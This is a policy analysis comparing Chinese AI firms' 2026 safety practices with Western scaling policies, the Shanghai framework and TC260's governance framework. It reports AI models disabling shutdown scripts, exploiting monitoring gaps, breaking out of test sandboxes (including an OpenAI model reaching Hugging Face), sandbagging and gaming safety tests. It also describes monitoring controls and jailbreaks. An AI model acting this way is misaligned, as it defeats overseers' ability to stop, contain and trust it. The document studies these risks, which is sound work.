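The AIIA commitments contain no comparable deadline, so it is harder to tell whether a company has kept them. The website that CAICT and the AIIA launched in July 2025 gives the public some information on company practice, but the same two organisations gathered the commitments. CAICT has also tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, but most of its published results do not name the model, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

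### Few models come with safety results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, counted how often leading Chinese developers publish safety test results. It reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, gives the main numbers. SemiAnalysis found a published result that it could match to the specific model for 31 models (3.6%). Only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately.

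In a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) describes the 3.6% figure as the share of releases accompanied by a published safety report. The share with results at launch was actually 1.1%, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to use a new model.

Neither figure shows how often companies broke their commitments. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, so most of the 857 must have been smaller models or variants of existing ones. The count starts almost four years before the AIIA commitments and includes Moonshot and StepFun, which were not among the 17 signatories. It includes no Western developers for comparison. Most importantly, the AIIA text commits companies to test their models and explain their limitations, but not to publish test results. A signatory could have met its commitments for all of its models among the 813, but outsiders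 would have had no way of knowing.

### Precautions with particular models

On 14 August 2026, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. This ability came partly from Zhipu training the model to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected security partners were to have access, in controlled environments, while Zhipu tested the model and strengthened its safeguards.

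*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Zhipu's own test results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm vulnerabilities in source code, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, but below Claude Mythos 5's 78.0%. According to the article, Zhipu had not intended the large jump on ExploitBench.

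A two-week delay can help if defenders use it to find and repair flaws before attackers get the model. Zhipu said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, and offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for more. But it announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing. Testing on such a schedule can lead to better safeguards but is unlikely to stop a release. Zhipu also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still withholding the main model's.

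Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 after release. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had found that the earlier GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. But GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

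Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026.

Moonshot also offered the model through its own paid service first. It promised to publish the full weights by 4 November, twelve days after launch, according to Willison's AI weblog (2026). The interval is close to Zhipu's, but Moonshot may simply have wanted a commercial head start.

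Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on 4 November and promised to publish the weights and system cards within days. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what the model can and cannot safely do. Thorbecke reports that the card ran to 81 pages and included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data it used in training (Chang, 2026, *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*). Filtering training data suits open-weight models better than most methods do. Tse and colleagues describe it as one of the most durable defences available, because nobody can reactivate a skill that the model never learned. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

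In its launch announcement, Tencent emphasised cybersecurity and biological safety, both of which concern misuse. It had been much more relaxed about the possibility of AI improving itself, which is central to current worries about loss of control. When Tencent announced an earlier preview of Hy4, it presented it as an achievement that the model had proposed and run experiments on its own training methods, and called this an early-stage "recursive self-improvement loop".

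Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek did commission a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) probably describes the results. It reports that a Chinese AI safety group found stronger safety controls than in earlier DeepSeek models, but that the model could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

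These findings are serious, and DeepSeek deserves some credit for paying someone to look for them. But V4 Pro was already in use by June, and AsiaOne published its report on 28 October, so the public learned of the problems at least four months after the model appeared. DeepSeek had also published no threshold for such behaviour, so the findings did not oblige it to act.

The evidence on Alibaba and ByteDance is thinner. Thorbecke sees Alibaba's new guardrails for its latest flagship model and its decision to keep a more powerful version closed as signs that it is taking safety more seriously. A closed model is easier to monitor and correct, but safety may have had little to do with the decision. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), leaders of Chinese AI companies describe Alibaba's more closed approach to certain models as a business decision. They were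 speaking in July, before the latest flagship, so Alibaba's reasons may have changed.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in October 2026 that ByteDance has a new safety department (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). The department may be a late fulfilment of the AIIA promise of a specialised safety team, or an expansion of an existing team.

### What outside evaluators found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the summer 2026 index, its researchers used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to return the questionnaire. Seven experts then graded the companies in each area on the American scale from A+ to F, where an A+ is worth 4.3 points, and the institute averaged their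 grades.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | D | F |
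| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F | F | F |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which the table leaves out, came second and third. All three Chinese companies scored below the top four, all American. But the French company Mistral came last, and xAI scored below Zhipu and Alibaba. The Chinese companies did worst where the index comes closest to frontier risk. All three got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release. Zhipu and Alibaba both scored higher than Meta on current harms.

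Chinese law is part of the explanation. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's previous *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised practices that Chinese rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. The 2026 index attributes the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to regulation. This would explain how Zhipu and Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks without publishing one. The small differences between companies mean little, because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The evidence also ends in June, before the release of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4.

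Concordia AI tests the models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July. In August, according to the newsletter that Wagner and Lindblad write for, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both reports can be right, because risk can rise while safeguards improve if the models' dangerous abilities grow faster. The May finding also fits the precautions of the following months, most of which were against cyberattacks. Thorbecke mentions another test, in which a Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan University found the basic building blocks of loss of control in five leading open-weight models.

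All these tests are becoming less reliable because Chinese models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months they went from almost never doing so to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in use, so good results are now weaker evidence than bad ones. The finding that V4 Pro could disable its shutdown software is therefore more informative than the finding that its controls had improved.

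### Compliance or initiative

One of two common explanations for this record is that Chinese developers do what the state requires and little more. Graylin, an AI specialist at the Asia Society who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, found that leading Chinese labs generally treated safety as a compliance obligation. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the labs' priorities. The 2026 index is harsher, calling complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity" towards existential risk.

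Some labs blamed a shortage of computing power. Several people told Graylin that American export controls left companies with less capacity for safety tests and made them more likely to cut corners. Tests do use scarce chips, but the companies making this argument also want the export controls lifted, and publishing a framework takes hardly any computing power.

The second explanation is that Chinese companies have begun to act on frontier risk on their own initiative. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, a newsletter article (Inferential Gap, 2026), points to Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 and what the article calls a billion-dollar bet on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It ranks both among the most significant frontier safety moves by any Chinese developer. Thorbecke takes a similar view of the whole industry but also sees pressure from Beijing.

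The table compares what each company did with what it had promised.

| Company | What it did | Had it promised this? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Co-wrote a framework for open weights | Partly; its own framework was due in February 2025 |
| Zhipu | Delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 | No |
| Moonshot | Reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | No; it signed neither text |
| DeepSeek | Commissioned a test for loss of control | No; the AIIA text does not require outside tests |
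| Tencent | Published a system card for Hy4 | Partly; it had promised to disclose limits and risks |
| Tencent | Included third-party tests of frontier risks | No |
| Alibaba | Added guardrails to its flagship | Only in general terms |
| ByteDance | Created a safety department | Yes, if it had no specialised team before |

Moonshot weakened its own model, and DeepSeek paid for a test that might have embarrassed it. These were the most demanding measures, and neither set of commitments required them. This is evidence against the view that Chinese companies do only what is required of them, at least for the second half of 2026. Graylin's conversations took place before these events, so they cannot rule out a later change.

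The precautions were not entirely unprompted, however. Before Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3, Xi Jinping had called for safe AI in his opening speech at the Shanghai conference. In September, the government's Governance Framework 3.0 added loss of control to its list of risks. The companies also had commercial reasons to reassure foreigners. Graylin reports that demand from abroad has become the main source of growth for Chinese labs, and Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. A company known for careless releases could lose foreign customers or invite a ban. These pressures would also explain why most of the precautions concern hacking, the danger most visible to foreign governments and customers.

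The companies probably do their ordinary safety work because of domestic rules, and probably took the precautions of 2026 out of a mixture of real concern, official signals and commercial interest. Whether they will take the same precautions again matters more than their motives, and little in their public commitments requires them to. Moonshot has published no rule on how much hacking ability is too much, and DeepSeek has published no threshold for holding back a model that disables its own shutdown software. Zhipu has at least helped to describe the conditions for a staged release, but Willison noted that when it launched GLM-5.4 in late November, it had made no public promise to delay the weights again.

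## How Chinese practice compares with Western scaling policies

Western developers write scaling policies to decide in advance when they will hold a model back, while Zhipu and Moonshot have so far decided case by case. The nearest Chinese counterpart, a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, has most of the same elements and is stricter than OpenAI's policy at the highest risk level, but no company has to follow it. The Western policies bind the companies that wrote them, although Anthropic, which published the first one in 2023, loosened its own considerably in February 2026.

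### The working parts of a Western policy

This section compares Chinese practice with four Western policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which METR quotes at length. Each starts with a list of risk domains, the kinds of catastrophe the developer commits to look for.

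| Developer | Risk domains | Biological capability that first calls for special safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat |
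| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | Chemistry and biology; cybersecurity; loss of control | Substantial contribution to a scenario that could end in catastrophe |

The Western companies' lists of risks differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks, which prompted most of the Chinese precautions of 2026, whereas OpenAI has applied its strictest safeguards because of a model's cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind has a category for manipulation, while OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework, as it explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Meta added loss of control in the second version of its framework. OpenAI tracks AI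 self-improvement but treats models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests as subjects for further research.

Within each domain, the developer sets one or more thresholds. OpenAI sets two, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention.

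"Meaningful help" depends on the point of comparison. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021, so the threshold does not rise each time a competitor releases something dangerous. Meta used to ask whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could stay below the threshold because a rival's model offered the same help. The second version of Meta's policy sets a better, lower bar by asking whether the model would "substantially contribute".

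The policies give developers the most discretion over evaluation. Meta tests a version of the model without its safety measures to learn what it could do if those measures failed, and it also considers the tools that people might attach to the model. But it has no fixed set of tests. It monitors general abilities during training and uses them as triggers, so a model that becomes good at programming must then be tested for cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024 and now writes that it cannot describe in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This accurately describes the state of the science, but it makes it hard for outsiders to show that the company has missed a threshold.

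Anthropic and OpenAI both require safeguards for models that reach a capability threshold. For models that could help a novice with a known weapon, Anthropic promises to keep or improve protections that include filters on the model's use, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the weights. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and also during development for models with Critical capability, whether or not it plans to release them.

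### How OpenAI's Critical threshold worked in practice

OpenAI had to apply the upper threshold on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the consequences. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, isolated the computers on which Astra could run code, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alarm is false.

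OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. This lends some support to Chinese labs' complaint that a chip shortage limits what they can devote to safety, at least for safeguards of this kind. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and set out the stronger safeguards under which OpenAI would release the model.

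The threshold therefore had real and expensive effects. The slowdown occurred partly because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. The episode exposed a weakness in the policy's design, since safeguards tied to measured capability give little protection when the measurement is too low. OpenAI is now revising the framework, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

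### Who decides, and who checks

The company itself decides whether to release or stop. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve deployment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. METR's December 2025 survey found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve policies and for halting development in eight, though it counted Anthropic's old policy.

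Outside checks are the least developed part. Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but it must send a report to outside reviewers only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic, can also ask for a review. Meta brings in external experts "where appropriate".

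Practice has recently gone beyond the written commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He adds that the accord AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 advocates similar steps for the whole industry. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In Basu's (2026) summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". In form, the accord is closer to the AIIA commitments than to a scaling policy, because a government gathers the leading companies and they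 sign a common text about how they will organise themselves.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy contained the strictest rule in the field. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment, regardless of what other companies did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

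Anthropic (2026) replaced this with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The company argues that if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had stopped. Anthropic therefore divided its policy into plans that it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot follow alone.

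The gap between what Anthropic recommends to developers and what it promises to do itself is widest for the most dangerous capabilities. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even a well-resourced group could steal the weights or reliably bypass the safeguards. Anthropic itself promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, apply them to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers.

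Anthropic still commits itself to delay in two situations. It will delay if it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case that the model is safe, until Anthropic can match their standard. A model is "highly capable" if it meets the threshold for automated AI research, which means that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI research by machines is dramatically speeding up progress. A model whose only dangerous capability was helping with a biological weapon would trigger neither commitment.

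In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, Anthropic employee Karnofsky (2026) points out that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. On this view, people had mistaken a revisable plan for a binding promise. That reading of the old text is correct, but a promise that a company has to revoke in public still has some value, because revoking it attracts attention and criticism. The new policy also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which make no exception for a company whose competitors are careless.

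Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He calls the company's recent steps voluntary and unilateral, and still considers halting AI development itself infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, and that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

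This makes Anthropic's pause look rather like Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 or Moonshot's decision to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro. In all three cases, a company under a mix of pressures took a costly precaution that none of its published commitments clearly required, and it remained free to act differently next time. The remaining difference is mostly that Anthropic has promised to document its decisions. It has to publish its reasoning regularly, say whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds, and get approval from its board and the Trust if it justifies going ahead mainly by what competitors are doing. Zhipu and Moonshot have made no such promises.

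### How good the Western policies are

Not every Western developer has clear limits and respects them, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI. Comparisons with China can easily overlook this. The study assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process.

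Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%. The gap between these combined best practices and the median company was widest in governance, where they scored 75% and 20%. Other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so better governance needs no scientific breakthrough, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices scored 28%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

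Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way of measuring them, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Measures against loss of control were mostly research plans. One can make similar criticisms of the AIIA commitments, which rely on "appropriate" measures and "realistic" baselines.

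The percentages need careful interpretation because the benchmark is demanding, and the researchers themselves consider low scores natural in such a new field. They graded what companies had written down, so a company that behaves well but writes little would score badly. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite and Meta's second version. Even so, a typical Western developer scores 18% and a Chinese developer without a framework would score zero, which is a smaller gap than the one between a working system and none. OpenAI's experience with Astra shows that a low-scoring framework can still be useful, since a vaguely defined threshold led the company to stop and spend money.

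### How the EU and California tie the policies to law

The EU is one of two jurisdictions that have given the Western policies some legal force. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers who sign the EU's code of practice must give its AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. According to the passage METR quotes, the framework must sort each systemic risk into tiers defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

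California's Senate Bill 53 leaves more to the company. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it does not specify the thresholds. A company that violates its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. Stelling and colleagues also consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. The penalty gives developers an unintended reason to make their commitments vague.

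Anthropic has responded by keeping its scaling policy for the measures it considers most important and meeting the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. A breach of the scaling policy is therefore not automatically a breach of the law.

China's rules on generative AI do not require a company to write a frontier safety framework or penalise it for ignoring one. The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies that put their models on the EU market, so a Chinese company that offers a sufficiently powerful model there might have to set risk thresholds under European law before China requires them.

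### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets out steps for developers that a Western safety researcher would find familiar: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing and evaluating the model, reducing the risk and governing the process. The guidance on open weights that Zhipu's staff helped write in 2026 builds on the framework.

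The framework sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warning. Both cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. To place a model in a risk zone, the developer considers the model's capabilities, the environment in which people will use it, and the source of the threat, which may be a criminal or the AI system itself. A model that poses a manageable risk behind a company's own filters can therefore pose an unacceptable risk if anyone can download it.

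In the green zone, the developer may deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, it should strengthen its safeguards and deploy the model only under controlled conditions. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

The yellow and red zones resemble OpenAI's High and Critical levels, but red and Critical have different consequences. OpenAI may continue to develop and even release a model with Critical capability if its safeguards are good enough, as it did with Astra, whereas a model in the red zone calls for suspension. How much stricter this is in practice depends on when the developer judges which zone the model is in. Because the deployment environment counts towards the zone, a company could argue that its safeguards had moved a dangerous model from red back to yellow, and then proceed much as OpenAI does.

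In a technical report released alongside the framework, the laboratory's researchers used the method to test recent models from China and abroad in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication or deception, and most models reached it for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and they wanted more detailed study before drawing firmer conclusions.

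An update in February 2026 focused on cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, and tested ways to reduce these risks. Its five subjects did not include biological or chemical weapons, although these had raised the most worrying open question in the first round. The clean result for cyberattacks was soon out of date, because a year later Zhipu judged GLM-5.3 too good at hacking to release immediately.

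The Shanghai work covers a broader range of risks than OpenAI's policy. It tests for deception and self-replication, for which OpenAI has no thresholds, and for persuasion, which OpenAI handles outside that policy. Chinese researchers have produced a framework that covers the same catastrophes as the Western ones and in places goes further, which counts against the view that they treat safety as a matter of content control.

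But the framework binds nobody. In its policy, Anthropic makes commitments about its own conduct, whereas the Shanghai document is advice from a laboratory and a safety organisation to developers in general. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other AIIA signatories did not promise to follow it, and a company that ignored a red line would break no commitment and face no penalty. The document shows that Chinese institutions can write a scaling policy, but it gives little information about what a Chinese company would do with a dangerous model.

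### One model under three sets of rules

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A developer has nearly finished a new model. In the developer's tests, people with ordinary undergraduate training succeed at a dangerous biological task much more often with the model's help than without it. The version planned for release usually refuses such requests, but testers find a reliable way around the refusals within a few days. The company wants to sell access through its own service next month and publish the weights soon afterwards.

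Under OpenAI's policy, the model has reached the High threshold because it gives novices meaningful help with a known threat. The company may not deploy it until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and the testers have just shown that they do not. Engineers must first add filters and monitoring, and the testers must try again. If the new safeguards work, the company can open its service. It could hardly publish the weights, since most of those safeguards would be lost when others ran the model themselves. If further tests showed that the model could also help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, it would reach the Critical threshold, and the safeguards would have to cover development too.

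At Anthropic the first steps would be similar, since the company promises to keep its existing protections or better ones for a model of this kind. It says it expects to meet its own recommended standard continuously but does not guarantee this. If it fell short and wanted to continue because competitors posed the same danger, it would need approval from the board and the Trust and would have to explain its decision in a Risk Report.

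Under the Shanghai framework, the developer would consider the test results together with who might exploit the model and how it plans to release it. A service behind strong filters would probably fall in the yellow zone, which allows controlled deployment, for example to vetted users. The same results could well put an open release in the red zone, in which case the developer should withhold the weights. The developer would be free to disregard either classification.

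As in the earlier example of a model that helps with a pathogen, the AIIA commitments would not stop either release. A modest filter might satisfy even the 2025 edition's promise to guard against abuse in high-risk scenarios, so the developer could open the service next month as planned and release the weights later.

| Decision | OpenAI's policy | Shanghai framework | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
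| Test for this danger? | Yes | Yes | Some testing, but not for this in particular |
| Open the service next month? | Only if improved safeguards hold | Under controlled conditions, if yellow | Yes |
| Publish the weights? | In practice, no | Not if red; in stages or to vetted users if yellow | Yes, with "appropriate" measures |
| Consequence of ignoring the rule | Criticism, and possibly a fine in California | None | Probably none, since the company may have kept its promises |

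The table compares written rules, and companies' behaviour may differ from them. A cautious Chinese company might withhold the weights without a rule requiring it, as Zhipu did for two weeks over a different danger, and a Western company might persuade itself that its filters were good enough. The rules matter most when commercial pressure is strong and test results are ambiguous. An OpenAI employee who wanted to delay a release could then point to a written threshold, whereas an employee of an AIIA signatory would have to persuade colleagues without one.

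### What a threshold can do for open weights

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can strengthen protections when the model's capabilities reach a threshold, and can keep adjusting them as it learns more.

The developer of an open-weight model has to make nearly all of these decisions once, before release. It can filter the training data, as Tencent did, or delay, but after that a threshold leaves it little choice except whether to publish. Mistakes also last longer. People keep finding better ways to use a released model, by connecting it to new tools or training it further, so a model that tested safely below the threshold may pass it a year later. The developer therefore needs a wider margin between the model's test results and the threshold before releasing it.

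Meta, which has published weights for years, deals with part of this problem. When it assesses a model, it distinguishes open from closed release and considers how people might enhance the model's capabilities. It also promises to update its report when a model moves from closed to open. Meta argues that openness improves safety because anyone can inspect the model. This is partly true, since the American government's testers examined GLM-5.2, and outside checks are the weakest part of the Western policies. But most outsiders can examine an open model only after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it in response to what they find.

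The missing thresholds matter more in China than they would elsewhere. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so a threshold applied before release is often the only one that could have any effect.

Open release also weakens other developers' thresholds. Once a capable model is available to everyone, a competitor can argue that its own model adds little to the danger, and Anthropic's policy now allows that argument. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safety standards also depends on what other developers do. It takes effect only if all competitors with a highly capable model can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, so it might not bind Anthropic if even one Chinese developer reached that level without publishing such a case.

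## How TC260 turns views on frontier risk into national standards

If Chinese developers ever have to set thresholds for dangerous models, the requirement will probably come through TC260. It writes both the Governance Framework and standards that companies must meet before the CAC lets them offer a service. Loss of control has become more prominent in the Framework since 2024, but the standards barely address it. They mostly cover content and data and are only now starting to cover agents.

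### The Governance Framework from 1.0 to 3.0

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The framework's stated aims were to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus on AI safety among governments, companies and researchers. All three versions of the framework pair a list of risks with technical countermeasures and broader governance measures. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as closer to a "toolbox" than to hard law.

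Version 1.0 already covered severe risks, including the danger that AI would make biological and chemical weapons easier to build, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* judged its treatment of frontier risks substantial. TC260 presented loss of control as a remote scenario. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

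In version 2.0, released in September 2025, TC260 made preventing loss of control one of its governance principles. It also added a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence to the scenario, before the bid for power. China Daily reports that in a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap".

According to Sheehan and Singer, the measures that version 2.0 proposed alongside the principle include human control at critical stages of an AI system, circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and removing sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. They also consider version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. For those risks, it proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread from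 open models to the products built on them. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* adds that TC260 rewrote its safety guidelines to cover every stage of a system's life. This matters for frontier risk because some dangers arise in training or testing, before there is any service to regulate.

TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. It drafted the text under the CAC's guidance with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

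The largest change for frontier risk in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is that it no longer treats loss of control only as a prediction. In the same group of model risks as hallucination, it lists models breaking rules to finish a task, taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving their evaluators, hiding their real abilities and refusing instructions. A separate box gives examples from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models also broke out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores.

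TC260 does not name the models, but the last example fits the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. AsiaOne reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the British AI Security Institute's testing sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted software) in August. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control and interrupt a model, and harder to trust the results of safety tests. This conclusion also bears on TC260's own main AI standard, which consists largely of tests.

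In the preface, TC260 observes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control. A preface creates no rules, so Tencent and others remain free to pursue such self-improvement.

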